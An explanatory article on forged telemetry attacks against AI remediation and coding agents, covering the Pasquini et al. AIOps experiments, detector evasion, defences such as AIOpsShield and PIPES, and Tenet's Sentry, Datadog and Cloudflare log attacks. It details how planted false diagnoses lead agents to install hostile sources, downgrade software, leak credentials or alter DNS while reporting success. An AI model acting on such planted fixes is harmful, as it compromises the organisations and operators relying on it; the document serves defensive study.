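# Forged signals in automated remediation and self-repair systems

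## How automated remediation works and where false signals enter

In automated remediation, software repairs faults in computer systems with little or no human work. A simple example is a supervising program that restarts another program after it crashes. In more elaborate setups, an AI system reads logs and recent code changes, decides which change caused an outage and undoes it. Security software does something similar when it deletes a file or disconnects a computer from the network without asking anyone.

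All of these systems act on signals, which are any data a system reads to decide whether and how to act, such as a log line, a measurement, an alert, a health check or a bug report. A forged signal is one that an adversary has created or altered to make the system act, act wrongly or fail to act. An adversary can sometimes forge a signal without breaking in, because many signals contain text or numbers from outside the organisation.

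Most signals in IT operations are telemetry, the data a system produces about itself. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, divides telemetry into logs (text records of single events, such as an error), metrics (numbers over time, such as processor load) and traces (records of a request's path through the services that handle it). AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, is the use of AI to detect, diagnose and fix faults.

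### The remediation loop

Suppose an online shop's web service begins to return errors. A monitoring tool counts them and sends an alert when the count passes a limit. Software that receives the alert searches the telemetry and the list of recent changes for a cause. It finds that a new version of the checkout code went live twenty minutes earlier and restores the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. If the program had only run out of memory, a restart might have been enough. The software then watches the error count and makes a new diagnosis if the errors continue. This cycle of observing, diagnosing and acting is the remediation loop. The loop is closed when the software acts on its diagnosis without human involvement.

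AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published a demonstration of its DevOps Agent on nearly the same problem. An alarm over server errors started the agent, which tested a series of hypotheses and found that a recent code deployment had caused the database to throttle writes (slow or refuse them above a set rate). Less than five minutes after the alarm, the agent had posted this analysis to the staff's chat channel and offered a choice between adding database capacity and rolling back the code change. It did not apply either remedy itself, so the loop stayed open.

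Microsoft's agent for its Azure cloud can diagnose a problem, choose an action, check permissions, execute or propose the action, and test whether the fix worked, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. In the document's example, the agent responds to an alert about high memory use. It finds memory use at 94% after a two-hour climb, no recent deployments, and a record that a restart solved the problem last time. After a restart, memory use is at 42%. Every input to that decision was a signal, including the record of the earlier incident, and a false one could have led to a different action or none.

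According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, a support ticket or a webhook (an automatic message from one web service to another) can start an investigation automatically, just as an alarm can. Before any diagnosis, the agent decides within seconds whether the new incident deserves its own investigation or belongs to one already under way, typically one from the previous twenty minutes.

### Three generations of decision-maker

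Fixed rules are the oldest way to choose a repair. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software in containers (programs packaged with everything they need), restarts containers that fail, creates replacements to keep the number of copies constant, and moves work elsewhere when a machine becomes unavailable. It detects some failures through health checks, which are short tests repeated at intervals. According to TechTarget, Kubernetes terminates and replaces a container that fails its "liveness" check, and stops sending traffic to one that fails its "readiness" check. Such a rule uses very little information, often just a yes or a no, and can trigger only the action specified in advance. This limits both engineers and adversaries, since someone who can make a liveness check fail can cause a restart but no other action.

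Statistical anomaly detection replaces a hand-set limit with a baseline that software computes from past data. For a metric x with a historical mean μ and standard deviation σ, a basic detector computes z = (x − μ)/σ and raises an alert when z passes a threshold such as 3. If a service normally has 20 errors a minute, with a standard deviation of 5, a threshold of 3 triggers an alert above 35 errors. These detectors take numbers or counts of log patterns as input and usually produce a score or an alert, and a person or a fixed rule then picks the action. Because the baseline comes from telemetry, anyone who can influence the telemetry for long enough can shift what counts as normal.

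Some learned systems also choose the action. Pasquini and colleagues cite earlier work by Molina-Markham and others, who tampered with telemetry to mislead network defences trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The attack relied on the strong assumption that the adversary already had high privileges inside the system.

The newest decision-maker is the agent, a language model that calls tools in a series of steps to complete a task. It reads prose as readily as numbers, including log messages, tickets, code changes and the step-by-step guides that engineers write for emergencies. Agents vary widely in what they are allowed to do. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in network and IT operations, ranks these systems by autonomy. The lowest level is a read-only assistant that retrieves and summarises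 information. Next are systems that suggest queries and causes, then systems that draft configuration changes and run safety checks on them. The highest level is a controller that keeps making changes and verifying the results.

Microsoft presents flexibility as the advantage of agents over scripts, which run the same action whatever the context. An agent might respond to the same symptom with a restart one day and extra capacity another, depending on what it has found. But this flexibility also means that the wording of a log entry can affect what happens next, because an agent, unlike a rule that only counts errors, uses the text of each error as evidence.

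The generations are also used together. In most of the setups that Pasquini and colleagues describe, a fixed rule or an anomaly detector raises the alert that starts the agent, so an outsider who can trip a simple threshold can reach the much more capable system behind it.

### Why telemetry contains outsiders' words

When someone requests a page that does not exist, the web server typically writes a line to its log. The server supplies the time and error code, but the visitor's computer supplies the address of the missing page, the page the visitor supposedly came from and the browser's description of itself, and the visitor can set these to anything. The log of a failed login may also contain the username exactly as someone typed it, whether or not that user exists. These are untrusted fields, the parts of a log, alert or report whose content an outsider can choose.

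Programs record input from outsiders as received because an engineer investigating a failure needs to see what caused it. Failures are also the events most worth recording, so an outsider can get input into a log by making a request that fails. Pasquini and colleagues used this in their staged attack on operations agents. They assume that the system has a public interface, such as a website, and that at least one item of telemetry includes, directly or indirectly, information passed through that interface. They do not assume that the attacker has an account on the system or knows how it works inside.

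Metrics can't carry text, but outsiders can still change the numbers. For example, they can request enough missing pages to push the count of "not found" errors past any alert threshold. Outsiders have the most control over tickets and bug reports, which consist almost entirely of text that someone chose to write. Security teams routinely act on such reports. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, Crowley (2026) reports that 77% of surveyed staff at security operations centres (SOCs, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for intrusions) said user-reported issues trigger a response, almost as many as the 78% who named automated alerts from their central log-analysis system.

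Systems usually protect messages between machines by authenticating the sender. A digital signature or a shared secret key can show that a log line came from the shop's web server and that nobody changed it on the way, which stops a stranger from sending logs in the server's name. But authentication can't show whether the text a visitor enters in the username field is true. The server did receive that text, so the signed log is accurate as a record of what arrived. Alerts from monitoring services have the same weakness, since a genuine service can send a properly signed alert that quotes a visitor's text or that the visitor's requests triggered.

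Signals can also be false without an adversary. A faulty health check on a fully authenticated machine can report a dead service as healthy. Establishing that a signal is true requires independent evidence, such as a second measurement by a route that the same person or fault cannot affect.

### What a forged signal can do

A forged signal can trigger an action that the system's state does not warrant. In the online shop, a burst of deliberately bad requests could push the error count over its limit and set off a restart or a rollback of code that had nothing wrong with it. The adversary needs to know only that some threshold exists. The harm depends on the action. Microsoft's *Run modes* warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime for its sample restart, which most businesses would survive. Deleting a file or disconnecting a machine can do far more harm.

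A forged signal can also steer the action a system takes in response to a real or apparent problem. It can make the system roll back the wrong component, block the wrong address, or install an older version of a program with a known security hole. Fixed rules leave almost no room for steering because the action does not vary, but agents leave a lot.

Finally, a forged signal can prevent an action. If the health checks on the shop's failing service keep passing, nothing restarts it. If an intruder makes the traces of an intrusion look like routine activity, neither the security software nor the people who rely on it will respond. Prevention is the hardest of these effects to notice because it leaves no unexpected restart or missing file to investigate.

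### Log injection and prompt injection

Log injection is much older than language models. It exploits programs that write untrusted input into a log without cleaning or encoding it first. If a program logs a username with its line breaks intact, one login attempt can produce what looks like two entries, the second of them invented. Other variants cut entries short. Pasquini and colleagues write that attackers often aim to hide malicious activity among misleading records, which harms incident response, audits and later forensic work. The standard remedies are to encode special characters and enforce a strict log format, which keep an outsider's text inside its own field but do not change what the text means to whoever reads it.

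In prompt injection, someone who controls part of a language model's input tries to replace the model's task with another. In the direct form, the adversary addresses the model. In the indirect form, the adversary's text sits in a web page, a database or a log until the model reads it. Models are vulnerable because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable marking to tell them apart. The term is sometimes used more broadly to include text that contains guidance but no commands, such as a log entry that gives a plausible but wrong cause and a matching remedy. Pasquini and colleagues distinguish this variant from classical prompt injection because the agent continues its proper task but reaches the adversary's conclusion. A filter that searches for commands may therefore miss it.

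### How far closed loops had spread by 2026

Closed loops with fixed rules are common. Kubernetes, for example, has automatic replacement of failed containers built in. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which oversees Kubernetes, found that 82% of container users run it in production (CNCF, 2026). That figure excludes organisations that do not use containers, and it does not show how many users have set up health checks.

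Closed loops with language-model agents are much rarer, and the products differ in whether they make changes themselves. In the AWS documentation of May 2026, the DevOps Agent investigates, names a root cause and produces a mitigation plan for others to carry out. By August, a developer's account, Classmethod's *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, described the agent making changes itself, each after an operator's approval. Microsoft's agent can act with or without approval, depending on a setting. Of the 13 operational systems that Bilal and colleagues examined, eight only read and analyse, and five propose changes or carry out limited ones. They found no system that demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance of its safety.

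In August 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat asked 140 of its readers and panel members about letting AI agents change production systems, the live systems that customers use. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 27% already let some low-risk agents make such changes without human review, while 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future. The 27% figure probably overstates how common autonomous remediation is, because respondents selected themselves and the question covered new code as well as repairs.

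The security survey *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) collected 536 responses, all from organisations that use AI or plan to. Among their uses, 39% named automated incident response, which could mean software that responds to incidents or only drafts a response for a person. Only 7% described their deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. SANS sells training rather than these tools, but a security vendor sponsored the survey and Bromiley works for another. In Crowley's SOC survey, which had 444 responses, 79% used AI or machine learning but only 36% had made it part of a defined workflow, which suggests that much of the use is individual analysts asking for help.

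Vendor surveys also suggest that AI is used more often to diagnose faults than to fix them without human involvement. In a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff by Splunk, which sells monitoring software, 62% said they often use agents to find out why a system broke (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*). In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, only 14% of security professionals allow AI to take remediation actions in their security operations center (SOC) with no person involved. Darktrace sells software that takes such actions, so it has little reason to publish a low number.

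A forger can still exploit a tool that only recommends remedies. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that a person might have to approve the agent's remedy, so they designed their false remedies to resemble common, valid fixes. People follow bad advice from these tools even when nobody has forged anything. In Bromiley's survey, about two-thirds of practitioners said that an AI security tool had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year.

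## Experiments on AI operations agents given false telemetry

In a laboratory test, Pasquini and colleagues used only public access to three web applications to plant false explanations in their telemetry. The AI agents maintaining the applications chose the harmful repair in about 90% of 180 trials. The study, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2026, was the first security analysis of AIOps agents.

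The adversary in the study does not know which model the agent runs on, which inputs reach the logs or whether a person checks the agent's advice. The researchers also assumed the defender was unaware of this kind of attack, because earlier work on such agents had treated telemetry as trustworthy. In a separate test, they gave the defender three prompt-injection detectors.

### How the attack unfolds

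The adversary first examines the public side of the site to learn what software it runs, and picks a repair that would weaken it, such as going back to an old version with a known security hole. The adversary then writes a short text that blames an ordinary fault on something plausible and presents the harmful repair as the fix. Finally, the adversary sends requests that fail, and some of the resulting error messages carry the text into the application's telemetry.

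The failed requests also push the error count past the alert limit, and the alert starts the agent. The errors are real, the log comes from the genuine server, and one entry seems to explain what went wrong. If the agent accepts that explanation, it recommends or carries out the attached repair, and the adversary can exploit the weakness the repair creates.

In one run on a social network application, the agent listed the available metrics and read three of them, covering network errors, dropped data and memory use. At its fifth step it opened the web server's log, which contained the planted text. It concluded that the server was too old for the site's encryption settings and that someone should upgrade it from a software source the adversary had named. In fact, the adversary's requests had caused the errors. The researchers point out that explicit repair advice like this has no legitimate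 place in an error log, yet the agent accepted it.

All three applications were free of faults when the trials began, so the correct diagnosis was that someone was sending bad requests. During a real outage, the agent would also find evidence of the true cause, and the trials do not show how often it would still accept the planted explanation.

### Results of the 180 trials

The experiments used AIOpsLab, a benchmark for comparing operations agents on realistic applications running in a test environment. Its three applications are a social network made of more than twenty small services, an online shop with over a dozen, and a hotel booking site.

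The experiments tested two types of agent on each application. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while Flash adds workflow supervision and can use past failures to guide later actions. Both could read logs, metrics and traces and run commands on the system. Each ran on two OpenAI models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

The adversary tried to make the agent do one of three harmful things. The agent could add a hostile software source, which would let the adversary install any code. It could roll a service back to a version with known security holes. Or it could weaken a configuration, for example by turning off encryption for health checks.

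These choices make 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, and five runs of each make 180 trials. Every trial began on fresh virtual machines. An alert started the agent when the application produced more than 100 errors in 60 seconds, and the agent then had 35 steps to propose a solution.

| What varied | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
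| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful outcome | Hostile software source | 88% |
| | Weaker configuration | 88% |
| | Older, vulnerable version | 93% |

Each rate in the table averages over all the other settings. The newer model was misled less often than the older one, and the researchers report that it more often noticed that the planted entries looked broken and out of place. The attack still succeeded in 82.2% of trials against Flash with GPT-4.1, the combination hardest to attack. An attacker who fails can also try again, so a model that is misled four times out of five offers little protection. The downgrade probably succeeded most often because it looks most like a routine rollback.

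The published counts do not quite match these percentages. The researchers list 13 failed trials for the hotel site, which would make its success rate 78% (47 of 60), not 82%. Adding two failures on the social network and five in the shop gives a total of 20 and an overall success rate of 88.9%. Eleven hotel failures, for a total of 18, would produce both the 82% and the 90%. The rates for agents, models and outcomes also fit a total of 18, so the mistake is more likely in the count of failures. *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, a summary for security managers by Koetzle and Pasquini, gives 89.2%, which fits neither total. The discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion.

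The researchers used another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge whether the agent's proposed repair matched the one the adversary wanted, even if the wording differed. They chose a model that none of the agents used in order to reduce bias. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors. A sample of 20 can't rule out an error rate as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), but the comparison was fairly simple. The success rate counts trials in which the agent recommended or made the harmful repair, not later break-ins.

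#### Why the applications differed

The hotel site was the hardest to attack because outsiders could put text in only one place, the web addresses that its traces recorded. Web addresses replace spaces and many other characters with codes, which garbled the planted explanation so badly that agents often ignored it. The social network copied outsiders' words into many readable error messages.

The online shop was protected instead by the large amount of telemetry that outsiders could not influence, which meant that an agent sometimes finished its work without opening a planted entry. For every 100 adversary requests, between five and six planted entries appeared in the shop's telemetry, compared with about 22 at the hotel site and 75 on the social network. The attack still succeeded more often in the shop than at the hotel site, which suggests that a few readable entries help an adversary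 more than many garbled ones.

The researchers also removed the alert and had the agent inspect the system on a schedule. They tested only Flash with GPT-4.1, five times on each application, and the attack succeeded in 11 of the 15 runs. An operator therefore can't prevent the attack just by making alerts harder to trigger.

### Why false diagnoses worked when ordinary prompt injection failed

For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanations with ordinary prompt injection. They took ten standard openings from public sources, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or to play a character without rules, and attached the harmful repair to each. They chose the conditions most favourable to the adversary: the social network, the ReAct agent and GPT-4o, with the model's external safeguards switched off.

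None of these attacks succeeded. In 53.6% of runs the agent identified the text as the work of a bot or an attacker, and proposed countermeasures. In 42.9% it ignored the text, and in the remaining 3.6% it ran out of steps. (These shares fit 28 runs, although ten openings with three runs each should make 30.)

The researchers think the attacks failed because developers have trained models to resist classic prompt injection. A false diagnosis does not resemble the attacks in that training, since the agent can accept it while still doing its task. Pasquini and colleagues call this adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system gets credit for a task through a shortcut its designers did not intend, and here the adversary provides the shortcut.

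The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between commands and false facts. Most of the ten openings were suited to chatbots, and a student's plea for help with a thesis would look out of place in an error log. Commands can work when they fit their surroundings, as Shah (2026) found in *LogJack* by planting repair instructions in cloud logs and giving the logs to eight models. In all five runs of each test, GPT-4o resisted an instruction presented as a system override but followed one that cited an invented company procedure. Mistral's Devstral 2 ran a planted command and justified it by saying that the logs documented the solution.

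A similar pattern appears in work on misinformation. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with false claims and found that they resisted plain misinformation. But when the models read misleading evidence that other models had refined over several rounds to make it hard to disprove, their belief scores for the false claims rose by an average of 93%.

### Why detectors missed the false diagnoses

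Several companies and research groups have built detectors that check text for prompt injection before a model reads it. Pasquini and colleagues tested Microsoft's PromptShields, Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 and DataSentinel, a research method that trains its detector against an adaptive adversary. They ran each detector separately on every line of the system's output. PromptShields and Prompt-Guard 2 missed all the planted explanations, and DataSentinel caught 15%. None raised a false alarm on clean text.

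Koetzle and Pasquini think the detectors missed the false diagnoses because these differ from the attacks on which developers train such tools, not because the detectors are broken. According to *Blind Spots in the Guard* (2026), developers calibrate detectors mostly on stock attacks that are recognisable as instructions. A log line that blames an error on an old server version need not look like an instruction. A detector also cannot tell from the line alone whether the claim is true, since that depends on the state of the server.

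Log formatting can hide even explicit commands from detectors. Microsoft's detector caught one of Shah's 32 planted texts and Google's caught none, though both flagged the same texts when they appeared without the log formatting. The timestamps, service names and error codes apparently made the commands look like normal records.

Filters that remove instructions have the same weakness as detectors. *CommandSans* (2025), which describes such a filter, acknowledges that an adversary can get past it by rephrasing an instruction as something else. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested agents with current defences. Planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data that the model mistook for trusted information, such as a message sender's name, succeeded up to 50% of the time.

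### How true details can mislead a reviewer

Agents often added facts of their own to the false diagnosis. In the social network run, the agent looked up the exact name and version of the web server and included them in its report. These details were not public, and the adversary had not supplied them. An engineer who checked the version number would find it correct, and might then trust the claim that this version had caused the errors.

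Many organisations rely on a person to approve changes before an agent makes them, and accurate details of this kind could make that check less effective. Pasquini and colleagues did not test how often human reviewers would approve the harmful repairs. Their published example does show that the agent's report could be more convincing than the adversary's own text.

Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, tested agents on everyday tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. In one example, a user asks for a meal from the best-rated restaurant, and a dishonest restaurant puts a false high rating in a field meant for describing its food. The agent orders from that restaurant, and a second model reviewing the order approves it because it matches the user's request and the apparent rating.

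In the delivery, in-store and travel tests, such attacks succeeded against agents running on Google's Gemma 4 in 84% to 95% of cases without defenses and in 29% to 50% with the reviewing model. The reviewer read the same false information as the agent and had no independent source to compare it with.

### Evidence from newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the AIOps experiment using 2026 models. Shah's tests from April 2026 come closest. They ran each model five times on each of 32 planted texts, for 160 trials per model. The agent's instructions allowed it to investigate and fix problems, but the test software intercepted every command, so none were executed.

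| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after reading harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
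| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column counts only cases in which the agent's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such cases, but it issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials and never did so after reading harmless logs, so the planted texts still seem to have influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued such commands at similar rates after reading planted texts and harmless logs, so the planted texts may have added little to an existing tendency.

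A model can also recognise an attack and still act on part of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged one planted command suspicious and removed an address that would have received data, but then issued the rest of the command, which would have changed a production setting.

The operator's instructions to the agent made a large difference. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not carry out fixes, Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials, but every other model did so in less than 2%. This does not remove the danger for organisations where someone else carries out the agent's recommendations, because Shah scored only the commands, not the advice in the reports.

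GPT-4o's 52.5% in these tests is not comparable to the 96% that Pasquini and colleagues measured. Shah required an exact match, while the judge in the earlier study accepted any equivalent repair. Shah also wrote the texts by hand and deliberately made some obvious, whereas Pasquini and colleagues adapted theirs to each application.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but on everyday tasks rather than IT operations. Their adversary had up to ten attempts per case and could revise the false text after seeing the agent's reasoning. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 84.7% of cases against Gemma 4 and 21.6% against Luna. The difference may overstate Luna's resistance, because Gemma generated the attacks on both models and the researchers had built many of the cases from Gemma's runs. Still, it fits the other evidence that models vary widely and that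 better ones are harder to mislead but not immune.

### AIOpsShield

AIOpsShield, a defence by Pasquini and colleagues, removes all text that outsiders could have written rather than trying to recognise hostile text. It relies on three properties of IT operations. An application produces a limited set of telemetry entries, which its operators can list in advance. Most entries have a regular structure, so software can separate the fixed wording from the parts that vary. And an agent can usually diagnose a fault without knowing exactly what an outsider typed.

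The third property is unusual. An agent that answers questions about web pages has to read what other people wrote on them, and a filter that removed that text would make the agent useless. An operations agent investigating failed logins may need to know how many there were and which service recorded them, but it can often do without the usernames.

In a set-up phase before the agent goes into service, the defender runs software that sends requests to every part of the application that accepts input, with a unique marker string in each input field. The software then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including versions the application has changed or encoded, to find where an outsider's text could appear.

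A language model next writes a template for each such entry. The template contains the entry's fixed wording and names each variable part, and the software labels the parts that contained the marker as untrusted. Real inputs may contain characters that the marker lacks, so the software tests the template by replacing the marker with five random strings of varied characters, all of which the template must match. If it fails, the model receives an error message and tries again. Ordinary software can derive the structure of telemetry in a strict data format without a language model.

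The following invented example shows what happens to a harmless line about a failed login.

| Stage | Log line |
|---|---|
| Set-up, with the marker as username | 10:42:07 warning: login failed, user MARKER is not registered |
| Template | [time] warning: login failed, user [username, untrusted] is not registered |
| A later entry, as the server records it | 15:20:31 warning: login failed, user anna_k is not registered |
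| The same entry, as the agent reads it | 15:20:31 warning: login failed, user User#12 is not registered |

If an adversary had put a false diagnosis in the username field, the agent would still have read only a label. The same input always receives the same label, so the agent can tell that one username failed a hundred times or appeared in two services' logs. Engineers can still consult the original, unchanged log.

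Encoding special characters is a standard remedy for log injection, but Choi and colleagues found that language models sometimes treat the encoded characters as real boundaries between fields. Removing only suspicious wording also fails to stop some attacks. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a test of AI that reads security logs, injections still succeeded at an average rate of 13.2% when the logs were sanitised, compared with 26.6% under a basic prompt.

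### How well the defence works

AIOpsShield's set-up phase produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks against agents using AIOpsShield, none succeeded, because it replaced every planted text before the agent could read it.

That result is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the researchers repeated the original attacks without adapting them to the defence. They also found the untrusted fields with the same search software they had built for the attack, so the adversary in the retest was unlikely to reach a field the set-up had missed, though a different search might find one. No outside group appears to have published a test of AIOpsShield.

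Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage in this search because they can read the application's source code and add entry points by hand. An adversary usually knows less, or at most as much if the code is public. The argument is reasonable for a thorough defender, but the adversary needs only one missed field. The list also has to be kept current, because a new release of the application may introduce error messages that have no template.

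The templates can be wrong as well. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person check them, since automatic tests can't guarantee that a template will match every possible input. *LLM-SrcLog* (2025), which describes another system for deriving log templates with language models, identifies two common errors. Some templates treat the whole entry as variable, and others mistake a fixed error phrase for a variable. In AIOpsShield, errors like these could lead the software to label too much of an entry as untrusted and so hide useful information from the agent. If a template is too narrow, an entry that fails to match it goes to the agent with the outsider's text intact.

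#### The cost to usefulness

The researchers tested whether AIOpsShield makes the agent less effective when there is no attack. They gave Flash with GPT-4.1 twelve tasks from AIOpsLab and ran each three times with the defense and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The test could not have detected every kind of loss. The agent failed every run on five of the twelve tasks, both with and without the defence, so those tasks could not have shown a drop in its success rate. The twelve tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a service that pointed to the wrong network port, and neither depends on what a visitor types. If a page crashed whenever a visitor's name contained a certain character, the name would be an important clue, and AIOpsShield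 would hide it from the agent.

#### What the defence does not cover

AIOpsShield filters only telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues note that it would not stop an adversary who can tamper with the agent's tools or the software supply chain. It may also fail on telemetry that has no regular structure. Tickets are a particular problem because the useful part is the user's own description, and replacing it with a label would leave the agent with almost nothing to investigate.

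An adversary can also still trigger an alert by sending bad requests. The agent will no longer read a false explanation for the errors, but it may choose an unnecessary repair on its own.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a method meant to let agents use outsiders' text safely. The agent can't see untrusted parts of a web page but can ask a separate, isolated model about them. That model may answer only in a fixed form, such as yes or no, a number or a date, so an adversary can't pass instructions to the agent through the answer. A false statement on the page could still cause the isolated model to give a false answer.

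The NVIDIA defence, PIPES, lets outsiders' text through if it suits the field it appears in. A language model compares each piece of text with a description of what that field should contain and who controls it. In the restaurant example, the field can be used to describe the food but not to set the platform's ratings, so PIPES removes the false rating. PIPES reduced the attack success rate from 84.7% to 2.3% for Gemma 4 and from 21.6% to 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agents completed their ordinary tasks at least as well as before. These tests were more demanding than the retest of AIOpsShield because the adversary could see the defence's reasoning and adapt to it.

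Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES does not check whether a statement is true. A false claim can pass if it comes from the expected source, belongs in its field and contradicts nothing more authoritative. A customer's invented but plausible account of a crash, submitted through the crash-report form, could meet all three conditions.

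## False alerts in Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare read by coding agents

More than 100 AI coding agents ran a security company's code after reading fake error reports, according to Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026). These agents belonged to real organisations, unlike the ones Pasquini and colleagues misled, which were maintaining test applications. A coding agent typically works on a developer's computer, where it can edit files, run commands and use stored passwords and access keys.

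Tenet, which sells protection for AI agents, published the findings on 9 June, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the company's commercial launch on 17 June. Tenet therefore had a reason to want alarming results, and almost all the press coverage relies on its account.

### Fake error reports in Sentry

Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. When a web page fails in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a report for the site's developers to read. The browser needs a key to submit the report, and visitors can read the code their browsers run, so the key can't be secret. Sentry's documentation page *Data Source Name (DSN)* describes these keys as safe to publish because they let people send reports but not read any, though it acknowledges some risk of abuse.

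This was a reasonable tradeoff when only people read the reports, since a false one would mostly waste a developer's time. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside tools and data, now lets developers connect a coding agent to Sentry and ask it to fix the errors it finds there.

Tenet calls its attack Agentjacking. An outsider copies a website's Sentry key from the site's code and uses it to send Sentry an invented error. The error report includes a command presented as a fix and formatted like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks an agent to fix the site's unresolved errors, the agent fetches the report and runs the command, which downloads and starts the outsider's program. The program has the developer's permissions, so it can reach cloud access keys and the addresses of private code repositories. Security software has little to detect, because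 the developer had allowed the agent to read Sentry and run commands.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the coding tool Cursor, with a success rate of 85%. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with usable keys, but the 85% can't be a share of those, since that would mean about 2,000 successes. The Hacker News (2026) describes the rate as the result of tests against more than 100 organisations. If each organisation counted once, 100 successes at that rate would take about 120 attempts. The rate probably covers only cases in which an agent read the planted report.

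An outsider could send false reports to any of the 2,388 organisations, but the number at real risk could be much smaller. A key on a website shows that the organisation uses Sentry, but not that its developers have connected an agent to Sentry or let that agent run commands.

#### Why warning the agents did not help

Tenet also told the agents, in their standing instructions, to treat data from tools as untrusted, but the agents ran the code anyway. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent which finds something resembling a real problem treats the fix as the result of its own investigation. A warning about outside data then has no effect, because the agent does not consider the fix outside data.

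That explanation fits the false diagnoses of Pasquini and colleagues, which also worked by becoming part of the agent's reasoning. But Shah found that a different kind of instruction, to report problems without fixing them, worked well with almost every model. A model can follow that instruction without recognising which text is hostile, though the developer must then make the repair.

### A blocked request in Cloudflare's log

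Tenet presented three further attacks, which it called Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas on 9 August. The most striking involved Cloudflare, which runs a firewall for its customers' websites and can also manage their domain records, the entries that direct web visitors and email to the right computers.

An attacker sends a request that Cloudflare's firewall is certain to block, and puts a false security finding in the User-Agent field, where a browser normally identifies itself. Cloudflare logs the blocked request, including that field. When an analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent mistakes the finding for a security scanner's output and changes the company's DNS records to fix the supposed problem. The company's web traffic and email can then go to the attacker, while the agent reports the issue as fixed.

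The firewall worked correctly, and the attack depended on the block because it put the outsider's text into the log. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* quotes Tenet as saying that the rule responsible was one of Cloudflare's managed rules, in a configuration Cloudflare recommends.

The agent also needed two permissions. In the Cursor demonstration, one connection let it read the log and another let it change the domain records, according to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*. The agent would not have seen the outsider's text without the first connection, and could only have recommended the harmful change without the second.

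The attack succeeded in 9 of 10 trials against Claude Code running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is wide, from about 55% to almost 100%. Even the low end is far above the 19.4% of trials in which the same model issued any dangerous command in Shah's tests.

Several differences could explain the gap. Shah gave every model the same fixed set of texts and used a simpler agent than Claude Code, while Tenet could adapt its text to one target. In a separate laboratory test, Tenet had one AI session write attacks against another and revise them after each refusal, since the refusals showed what wording the target would accept. If Tenet refined the Cloudflare text similarly, its result is closer than Shah's to what a patient attacker could achieve, because anyone with access to the same agent can test attacks in private.

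### Datadog alerts and a second AI

Datadog, a monitoring service, also issues keys that let web pages submit data. Tenet found more than 2,700 of these keys in public web pages and their accompanying technical information. It used such a key to plant a false urgent alert in a Datadog log. When an engineer asked Claude Code to check for errors, the agent ran Tenet's program, which collected cloud credentials and sent them out.

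Datadog intends these keys for the part of a website that runs in visitors' browsers, where they can't stay hidden. SC Media calls them leaked, which wrongly suggests carelessness. Replacing a key would help only until someone read the new one from the page.

The last demonstration again used Sentry, which has its own AI, Seer, for analysing errors. When Cursor asked Sentry about a planted error, Seer read the false report and presented the false repair as its own finding. Cursor accepted the analysis and ran the command.

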